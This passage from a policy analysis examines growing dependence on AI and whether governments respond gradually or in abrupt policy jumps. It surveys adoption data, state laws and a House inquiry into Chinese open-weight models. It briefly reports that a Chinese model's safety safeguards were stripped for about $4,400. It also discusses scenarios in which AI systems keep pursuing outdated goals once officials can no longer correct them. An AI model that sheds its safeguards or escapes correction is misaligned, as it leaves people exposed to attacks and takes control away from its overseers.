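Businesses have also begun to underestimate their own adoption of AI. In early 2025, around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched those plans, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). In the latest data, use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months before. If firms underestimate how quickly they will adopt AI, officials who rely on their forecasts will underestimate it too.

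Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a McKinsey survey in which 88 percent of respondents worked for organisations that used AI in 2025. Firm size explains some of the gap, because the Census Bureau's headline figure counts small and large firms equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the Bureau's data and finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

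The share of workers who use AI depends on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), an article for the polling company Gallup. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) puts weekly use at 28 percent, based on a two-year study by Gallup and two partners.

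These surveys show that use is widespread and growing, but they would count both the correspondence office and the payroll team in the earlier example simply as users.

### How much work people hand over

Many users still delegate little to AI. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey regularly used AI, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. That suggests shallow use on average, though a firm can depend completely on AI in a single function, as the payroll team does.

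The use of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, is a closer measure of delegation. In the 2025 McKinsey survey, for nearly every business function, fewer than 10 percent of organisations had moved beyond trials of agents. The share was higher in the technology sector, at 24 percent for software engineering and 22 percent for IT. These figures are about a year old, a long time for a technology changing this quickly.

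Anthropic publishes data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. It separates "automation", in which a user tells Claude to complete a task, from "augmentation", in which they work on it together. Stanford HAI reports that automation made up 41 percent of conversations at the start of 2025, 49 percent in August and 45 percent in November. It infers that automation is becoming more common, but figures that rise and then fall are weak evidence of a trend. The measure also counts every conversation equally, whether the user asks Claude to translate a menu or to decide whom to hire.

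### Judgement handed over in private conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines more closely what people delegate. Its four authors, two of them at Anthropic, used AI to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

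- The AI could give the user a false picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user could let the AI make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user could hand over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8 percent. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of use.

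The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent they found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

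The researchers looked for a trend in a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to them. Different people may have started to submit ratings, or users may have come to trust AI and confide in it more. The data covers only conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend may not hold for all conversations.

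Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, which supports the earlier inference that growing dependence would produce few complaints. A company or regulator that waited for users to complain would miss much of what the study found.

The study is less informative about dependence itself. Its reliance scale defines a severe case as someone who cannot function without the AI, but the study rates single conversations, so it cannot track a person's reliance from month to month. It also covers consumer accounts, so it provides little evidence about whether a hospital or a ministry could manage without AI systems.

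### Delegation after budget cuts

Organisations sometimes delegate work to AI because they lack the staff to check its output, whether or not they trust the technology. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does, had become "untenable". He said the department no longer had the staff or contract support for it, and would have to let the tools do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

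Rojas's conditions were that agents should have as few privileges as possible, and should run without a person only where an agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and can isolate the systems. Rojas also wanted continuous monitoring and more national regulation of AI, citing railways and nuclear energy as past examples of good regulation.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wanted to keep humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible. Other speakers focused more on controls around the system. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration use only selected models whose output they believe they can trust, and monitor them continuously. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health wanted to set up rules and financial controls immediately,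 because doing it later would be "like herding cats".

One official's conference remarks illustrate a route to dependence that adoption surveys would miss, though they do not establish how a whole department works. Staff cuts came first and AI filled the gap, whereas people often expect AI to make the cuts possible. Restoring human checks would require money to rehire people, and the checks were removed because money was short. The department could therefore recognise the problem and still be unable to reverse the decision by itself.

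### What it would cost to do without AI

The time AI saves is a rough measure of the cost of withdrawing it, provided people could still do the work themselves. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and estimated that it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 percent reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of the hours saved.

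If AI disappeared tomorrow, most workers would lose little time, but a small group would lose a full working day or more each week. An average can hide this difference. The State Department estimates that its chatbot saves staff about two hours a week, which might mean two hours for everyone or a full day for a quarter of them. These figures are also people's own estimates, which become meaningless once nobody knows how to do the task without AI.

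Job cuts are one sign that an organisation has given up its fallback. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count excludes hiring freezes and posts that companies don't refill, so it would miss the two payroll clerks who retired. It could also overstate AI's effect, because a company may prefer to blame technology for cuts it would have made anyway.

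Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, but only about 18 percent of businesses were using AI. If all the reported changes came from AI users, almost a quarter of users had seen their employment change, and about one in nine had fewer employees as a result. These shares are upper limits because firms not counted as users may also have reported changes. That probably happened when the Bureau first asked the question two years earlier, since slightly more firms reported a change than were using AI by its narrower definition.

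Skills can also disappear while the staff remain. Stanford HAI notes recent evidence that heavy reliance on AI may slow people's learning over time. This would take longer to show up than experienced workers getting out of practice, because a firm can draw on its older employees until they retire. The number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024. AI may be only one of the causes, but fewer beginners now will mean fewer experienced developers later.

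Losing a skill is not always serious. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The loss matters more if the replacement can fail for everyone at once, or if people need the old skill to notice when the new system is wrong.

It also matters whether an organisation loses one supplier's AI system or AI altogether. An organisation that can easily switch to another company's system depends on AI but not on its supplier. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress, who spoke at the same conference as Rojas, described AI as "more like a utility than a capital investment" and wanted suppliers to be flexible. If suppliers are interchangeable, a government can act against an unsafe one without much disruption, but managing without AI altogether would be no easier.

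### When dependence raises the threshold

The benefits agency in the earlier example shows how delay makes action more disruptive. Suppose the agency discovers a fault in its AI system and wants to switch it off for ten working days. In the first year, staff can process 78 percent of claims by hand, so the agency ends up 2.2 days behind. By the fifth year, they can process 30 percent, and the same shutdown leaves it 7 days behind. The official who orders the shutdown then has to justify more than three times as much disruption to deal with the same fault.

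More people would also be likely to fight a proposal, because managers have built the savings into their budgets, claimants expect quick decisions, and the supplier has more revenue to protect. In the friction model, this opposition would raise the threshold, C.

The simplest way to add this to the model is to let the threshold rise with the total signal, T, which represents the dependence that the government has not yet dealt with:

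C = C₀ + aT

C₀ is the threshold with no dependence, and *a* is the amount that each point of unaddressed dependence adds to it. A jump happens when T exceeds C. If *a* is below 1, that means

T > C₀/(1 − a)

The following table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example of constant growth. The yearly signal is 0.5, the partial response is a tenth, and C₀ is 3.

| Value of *a* | Total signal needed for a jump | Year of the jump | Size of the jump |
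|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 9 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 11 | 3.43 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 14 | 3.86 |
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 19 | 4.32 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | Never | None |

Modest feedback delays the jump and makes it larger. Slightly stronger feedback prevents the jump, because with these numbers the total signal approaches 5 without exceeding it. The government's small measures then only just keep up with new dependence, and an accumulated error of about 4.5 remains indefinitely. An observer might see a steady series of minor reforms and conclude that policy was working well.

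When growth is faster, as in the earlier example where the yearly signal doubles, raising *a* from 0 to 0.4 delays the jump only from year 4 to year 5 but roughly doubles its size, from 3.49 to 7.14. As long as *a* is below 1, a signal that keeps growing will eventually exceed the threshold. If *a* is 1 or more, it never will, because each additional point of dependence creates at least as much resistance as pressure.

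The rising cost of acting might also obstruct small measures, which can make a large change more likely. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and the government does nothing below the threshold. The total signal then rises by the full 0.5 every year, and the jump that had disappeared comes back in year 11. A large change is therefore least likely when small measures remain easy and large ones become harder. That seems a plausible description of AI policy, since a guidance note is easy to issue however much an office depends on its AI system.

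A major outage could add to the pressure for action, but it could also discourage action by showing everybody how much they need the system.

The threshold may rise faster for some actions than for others. Banning AI from payroll becomes more expensive with every clerk who leaves, but requiring a company to train one person in the tax and overtime rules costs about the same each year, as long as somebody is still available to teach them. Rising dependence would therefore tend to rule out withdrawing AI before it rules out keeping trained people as backups. New technology could also lower the cost of acting, for instance if a cheap alternative system became available or AI made it easier to train replacements.

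Nobody has measured *a* in these examples, and the straight-line relationship is assumed for simplicity. The calculation shows that a growing problem leads to a punctuation if pressure to act grows faster than the cost of acting, but not otherwise.

### Why a state might become less responsive

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressure itself could weaken. States have needed their people to work, pay taxes and staff government offices, which gives officials a reason to listen to them even between elections. If AI did most of this work, officials could ignore public discontent with fewer consequences for themselves. Jedlička summarises the end point as an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but lacks democratic participation. In the earlier weighted index, officials would put less weight on citizens' complaints, so even a severe problem might produce only a weak signal.

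Current adoption figures fall well short of showing that AI will permanently disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path to permanent disempowerment into three steps, in which people would first transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Each step needs its own evidence. Widespread delegation is evidence for part of the first step, but people may still have the right to overrule AI systems and the means to replace them.

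Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers a more detailed account of how the last step might happen. It imagines governments around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower problems, much as Jones and Baumgartner describe, but Sahoo expects it to do lasting damage through three processes:

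1. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make vivid, short-term issues seem more urgent than slow ones.
2. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention. Experts leave, and the government gradually loses the ability to plan without AI.
3. The AI systems continue to pursue the values that people gave them years before, and officials no longer have the expertise to change them.

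The second process is the main departure from Jones and Baumgartner. In their theory, officials who finally notice a neglected problem can still respond to it. In Sahoo's, neglect reduces that ability, and below a critical level the government no longer has the means to rebuild it. Sahoo's simulations reach this point in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention to important problems delay it to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it.

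These dates come from equations and parameters that Sahoo chose, not from observed rates of decline, so they are not forecasts. The conclusion that safeguards only delay the decline depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards decay along with everything else. A rule with its own protected budget might not decay. Sahoo accepts this possibility and proposes constitutionally protected funds for prevention and a requirement that humans deliberate over some major decisions even when that is slower.

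Jedlička, who objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

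The friction model cannot represent the effect of expectations, because its signals reflect only how much a problem has already grown. An expectation could produce a large policy change while dependence was still low and easy to reverse. The change would come early but might be badly aimed, because people would be reacting to a danger they had only imagined. It might also provoke a countermovement from those who already relied on AI.

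Jedlička uses history to suggest what could happen, not to estimate how strong resistance would be. Sahoo gives precise dates for decline but makes little allowance for people who fight back. The model most needs evidence on whether political mobilisation grows faster than withdrawal costs, and neither source provides it.

### Whether AI could help governments notice

AI could also make governments more responsive by reducing the work of finding and reading information. *Who's in Charge?*, for example, used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations, which would take a person more than twelve years of full-time work to read at one minute each. The analysis found patterns that appear only once in several thousand cases. More than 95 percent of the main model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, although the initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

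A benefits agency could use similar methods to check how often staff accept the system's recommendation unchanged, or which tasks nobody has done by hand for a year. In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, this would lower information costs, and it might lower cognitive costs if the results reached somebody whose job was to act on them. Some officials already use AI to follow events. Will mentions North Star, a State Department tool that monitors the media and saves staff time.

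Better information would not remove the other obstacles, such as leaders' limited attention and pressure from interest groups. AI might make the competition for attention worse, as Sahoo expects, by letting every interest group cheaply produce more reports and more alarming stories.

A government that used AI to monitor AI would depend on AI in another way. Rojas's plan partly relies on automated monitoring to make up for missing staff. If the monitoring tools and the systems they monitor came from the same supplier, one fault could disable both. People who had stopped checking decisions themselves might also be unable to tell whether a reassuring report was correct.

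Even so, better monitoring could help considerably if it came early. In the example with *a* at 0.4, the threshold is 3.4 in year 2 and 4.3 in year 10. Early information would also make small measures more useful, because staff who remember the old procedures could still teach them.

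## What governments have done about AI so far

If Jones and Baumgartner's theory applies to AI dependence, policy should at first change little while dependence rises (stasis), and then rules or spending should change abruptly (a punctuation). That change would be an overcorrection if its burdens plainly exceeded what the problem warranted. Later reversal of a measure may suggest overcorrection, but only weakly, because governments also drop good policies after elections or under pressure from industry.

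Stasis, in which governments underreact to a growing problem, is hard to establish for AI dependence. The surveys described earlier show that AI use has grown quickly, but nobody has tracked over many years how well organisations could manage without it. If dependence is still slight, a government that does little about it is not underreacting.

### Attention before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The number of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Across 75 countries, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the number in 2016, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025).

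| | Earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 131 | fewer than 102 | 102 |
| AI laws passed by American states | 1 (2016) | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Federal regulations on AI | 1 (2016) | 25 | 59 | 58 |

Congressional attention to AI clearly jumped after ChatGPT's release, with the number of witnesses rising sevenfold in a year. The change in lawmaking is less clear because the number of new state laws per year was already growing by an average of 74 percent annually from 2016 to 2023. It then grew by 167 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025.

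The biggest jump in state laws came a year after the jump in hearings. This fits the friction model, because calling a witness requires much less agreement than passing a law. But most state legislatures finish their sessions by July, so many of them had little time to draft a law about ChatGPT in 2023 even if nobody objected to one.

New laws remained common afterwards, so the increase looks more lasting than temporary. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. Only 29 states had passed one, down from 39 a year earlier, although ten of the others were still in session. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous"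 ones. Brennen thinks this pressure may have reduced the number of states that acted, but did not dramatically reduce the number of laws.

These counts reflect legislators' interest in AI better than the effect of the laws they passed. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites a separate tally in which states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, and only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. There were almost as many federal regulations in 2025 as in 2024, but their direction changed. Stanford HAI's count includes executive orders, and one from 2025 instructed agencies to suspend or rescind measures they had taken under President Biden's AI order.

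National laws have grown more slowly. The G20 countries had none on AI in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count.

Federal spending on AI did not jump in 2023. Stanford HAI's cumulative totals for contracts and grants imply that the government spent about $2.4 billion in 2021, $4.0 billion in 2022, $4.9 billion in 2023 and $5.9 billion in 2024. Growth slowed from 64 percent in the year of ChatGPT's release to 22 percent in the next. This fits poorly with a theory that expects budgets to be the most punctuated part of policy, though one spending series is a poor test of predictions about many programmes. Most of the money also paid for AI research rather than for responding to AI's risks.

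Politicians did not necessarily lead the new debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards, the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks.

### Which problems the measures address

A government could pay a lot of attention to AI without paying any to dependence on it. The table sorts examples of recent measures by their main target. Most of the examples come from Stanford HAI and Brennen, and the employment example comes from the Free State Foundation (2026), an American think tank.

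| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capability | California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to assess critical risks. The federal government has delayed the release of some models. |
| Security | A federal rule limits transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern". |
| Incidents and harm to individuals | States regulate companion chatbots. A federal law bans sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. |
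| Jobs | New York bars state and local government from using AI in ways that displace government jobs. |
| Competition | Executive orders remove rules, speed up the construction of data centres and promote exports of American AI. |
| Dependence | Montana requires a means of human override where AI controls critical infrastructure. Several governments are building their own computing capacity. |

Legislators have not organised their work on AI around dependence. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses at congressional hearings into 12 subjects, none of which is dependence. The largest are general AI governance, with 113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025, and national security and defence, with 74. Some witnesses may have raised dependence under another heading. Dependence is also absent from the law firm Goodwin's (2026) list of the main concerns of American AI regulation, which includes companion chatbots,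 mental health and the use of AI in "consequential decisions".

When governments worry about dependence on AI, they mostly worry about relying on foreign suppliers. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, partly because governments wanted access that another country could not cut off. Domestic clusters protect ministries from foreign pressure but do not help them manage without AI.

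Some measures with other aims might do more. New York's rule is meant to protect jobs, but it could also keep people in government who know how to do the work by hand. A right to opt out of an AI decision could have a similar effect, because an agency can honour it only if somebody there can still make the decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to offer an opt-out, and that its replacement in April 2025 removed the requirement. The replacement kept human oversight, appeals and the inventories of AI uses that agencies have had to compile since December 2020.

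An inventory lets officials see which systems they run, but not which ones they could do without. Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar imbalance in North Carolina, where the state is required to record its AI systems but the AI-specific procedures for challenging a decision are still advisory. They also cite a review of public records in which fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements could be verified as implemented, so agencies may not be carrying out some of these duties.

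Legislators have moved much faster on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California and New York passed laws on them in 2025, when lawsuits, including one over a teenager's suicide, drew politicians' attention to the subject. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 bills and enacted 14, in six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled ones. Most of the new laws build on the two from 2025, for instance by requiring a warning that the chatbot is not human.

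The change was abrupt, but it looks more like imitation than the release of accumulated error. The product was fairly new, the victims were identifiable, and legislators had a text to copy. Trump's order had also exempted child safety from the federal campaign against state AI laws, which made it a relatively safe subject. These laws address some of the harm from relying emotionally on a chatbot, but not whether an organisation can function without AI.

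### Quick action where few people had to agree

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving people more control over their data.

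The order was abrupt but not late. A single regulator could issue it under existing privacy law, without waiting for a parliament, so the decision was relatively easy to reach. The authority had set conditions for lifting the block and got most of what it asked for, so the block worked more like a bargaining tool than a failed ban, though its quick reversal may look like an admission of overreaction. The same order would disrupt far more work today than it did then, when the product was four months old and few people can have become unable to work without it.

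The White House has also avoided Congress by using voluntary commitments. AI companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

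This is a noticeable change of direction for an administration that began by revoking AI rules. We can learn little about friction in Congress from the accord's timing, since no legislator had to vote for it. Voluntary agreements are relatively easy to reach, but somebody still has to check that the companies do what they promised. Until the auditors have started work, it is too early to tell whether the accord is worth the effort or changes much. The commitments announced so far concern the companies' own safety practices and would not help their customers manage without AI.

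Voters can also bypass a legislature. On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Brennen notes that for 15 years, state laws on data centres did little except grant tax breaks. States had passed 28 data-centre laws in 2026 by July, only one more than by the same date in 2025, but many of the new ones increased state control. Oklahoma required electricity companies to recover the costs of serving data centres from the data centres. Idaho limited where data centres could buy cooling water. Dozens of cities had paused data-centre construction, and a handful had banned it permanently.

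These measures come closer to a punctuation than any others here, and a simple count of laws would have missed it. It is less clear that they came late, because the building boom is recent. Whether they are excessive depends on the measure. A rule that makes data centres pay for their own grid connections is easy to defend, but a permanent ban may only move the data centre and its pollution to the next town.

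People who live beside a data centre know how it harms them and whom to blame, which is seldom true of people whose colleagues are gradually losing a skill. The votes therefore show how quickly opposition to AI can form when the harm is local and visible, but they are weak evidence of how voters would respond to dependence on AI.

### Laws that politicians softened before they took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed one of the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination. It covered decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the law's main duties until mid-2026. In a December 2025 order, Trump singled the law out as onerous, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Colorado replaced the law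 with a much narrower one in May 2026.

The theory of accumulated error adds little to a political explanation of this apparent overcorrection and retreat. The law's main duties had not taken effect, so nobody could observe what they cost or how much discrimination they prevented. Legislators were reacting to predictions about the law, and to pressure from a governor and a president who disliked it. They also had not acted late, because they were trying to prevent discrimination before AI decisions became routine.

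The case also suggests a different path from the one Jones and Baumgartner emphasise. Colorado's legislators overcame the friction of passing a law but met most of the resistance afterwards, when companies and officials had to work out how to comply. Texas legislators met resistance earlier, and removed most private-sector duties from a broad AI bill before passing it in 2025.

The European Union acted more like Colorado. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. Bans on some uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect that August. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems by more than a year, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU amended the Act in 2026.

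Such a delay can mean that the original law was too demanding, that the timetable was unrealistic, or that companies lobbied well. Only the first would make the Act an overreaction, and the postponement alone is not enough to tell which explanation applies. The Act is still evidence against the idea that governments always wait for a shock, since the Commission had a proposal ready more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

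Changes of government explain other reversals. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. That May, his administration rescinded a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models that Biden's officials had issued in January. In neither case had anyone first shown that the measure imposed a greater burden than the problem warranted.

### Chinese models in American companies

The clearest attempt to deal with a form of AI dependence was an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own servers. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives, published it on November 20, 2026.

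In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the chairs compare these models with two earlier Chinese technologies, and write that in each case the warning came early and the response far too late. The first is telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The second is drones made by DJI, which police departments, farmers and power companies were already using widely when the federal government restricted new foreign drones in December 2025.

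This is close to Jones and Baumgartner's account of late responses, and it comes from politicians describing their own government. However, the chairs chose two warnings that they believe proved correct and did not include any that proved false.

Their investigation began in April 2026 with letters to the rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. It expanded in July to the delivery company DoorDash. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed:

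- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
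- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their spending would not have shown that they used the models. The committees therefore also looked at downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are weak evidence of use, since an engineer may try a model once and delete it, and even weaker evidence of dependence.

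DoorDash's answers about switching are more informative than Airbnb's figures, which show how much work Airbnb's models do but not how hard they would be to replace. DoorDash said that replacing one model in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. By this measure, it uses Chinese models widely but depends heavily on a few at most.

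The chairs' warning is much graver. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they expect removing Chinese models to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if the models become established. They base this forecast largely on Huawei. According to the foreword, replacing models built into other products can take months. Software may be easier to replace than thousands of radios on cell towers, but it is harder to find, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into something else without disclosing its origin.

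The chairs are also concerned about dependence on Chinese suppliers. Their main remedy is a national effort to build American open-weight models that match Chinese ones on price and performance. This could reduce dependence on China, but cheap, capable American models might also lead companies to give AI more work and become more dependent on it in general.

Open weights also protect users to some extent. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer changes its terms or withdraws it, whereas a company that rents access to an American model over the internet can lose that access overnight. The chairs argue more convincingly that a company that has built its products around one family of models could be stuck with an ageing version if it loses access to later ones. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and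 Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The committees make 12 recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They would also bar them from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can tell what they are using. Most private companies could carry on as before.

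These restrictions are narrower than a general ban, and DoorDash's estimate suggests that many uses would be easy to switch now. A government that had learned from the Huawei case would act before dependence builds up. But a rule based on a model's country of origin doesn't account for how hard it would be to stop using the model, unless officials consider this when granting waivers.

Some of the evidence of danger also supports a different remedy, stronger defences. The chairs cite a newly released model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's safeguards initially blocked about 95 percent of harmful requests, and removing most of those safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. The chairs also describe attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek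 model. Attackers could download such models even if every American company stopped using them, so banks would still need stronger defences.

This form of dependence got attention before a crisis, when others have not, for three reasons. One of the two committees exists specifically to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so the trend already fell within its remit. Huawei had provided a precedent and shown what such dependence could cost. Outside experts had also made the argument, including the think tank CNAS (2026), which warned in June that widespread adoption of Chinese AI creates "structural dependencies".

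Congressional committees emphasized security before dependence. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) presented the inquiry as one into national security and cybersecurity. By November, dependence was in the headline of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). This case is a poor guide to how soon Congress would notice a hospital's dependence on an American supplier, which involves no foreign rival and which no committee has a mission to find.

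Rivalry with China could also produce a stronger response than dependence alone would justify. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state outlet Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. These experts have an obvious interest in saying so, and American developers have an interest in seeing their competitors restricted, but neither interest shows what the restrictions would cost.

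The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology and stop buying it (EconoTimes, *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems*, 2026). *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the order does not cover private use and that products other companies have built on DeepSeek's models will be hard to trace. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no sign of a blanket ban on Chinese models by mid-October.

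In the friction model, these are partial responses, and the chairs' report is a signal that a larger one is needed. Congress will have acted earlier than it did on Huawei if it adopts the recommendations while companies can still replace most of their Chinese models within days. If it waits until an attack or a sudden change in Chinese licensing forces a decision, companies may have far more to replace, and legislators may be unwilling to distinguish a tool for summarising emails from a control system.

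## When slow indicators have moved governments

Nobody publishes a regular measure of AI dependence, but governments have measured many other slow-moving problems for decades. Their responses to those problems give some idea of whether officials act on a steadily worsening number or wait for a crisis. The pooled studies of budgets and laws cannot show which, because they do not track how serious each problem was.

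### Unemployment, crime and poverty

Jones and Baumgartner compared the annual number of congressional hearings since the Second World War with official figures on unemployment, violent crime and poverty. They chose these subjects because policymakers widely used the figures, so a lack of measurement could not explain any mismatch. They also took account of political ideology and of public concern, measured by the share of people who told Gallup pollsters that the subject was the country's most important problem.

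The table gives the t-values from their regressions. A t-value is an estimated link divided by its standard error, so values further than about 2 from zero are unlikely to arise by chance.

| Subject | Official figure | Link between figure and hearings | Link between public concern and hearings | Variation in hearings explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Unemployment rate | 0.8 | 4.0 | 78% |
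| Crime | FBI violent crime index | 2.9 | −0.6 | 71% |
| Poverty | Families below the poverty line | −3.1 | −0.7 | 28% |

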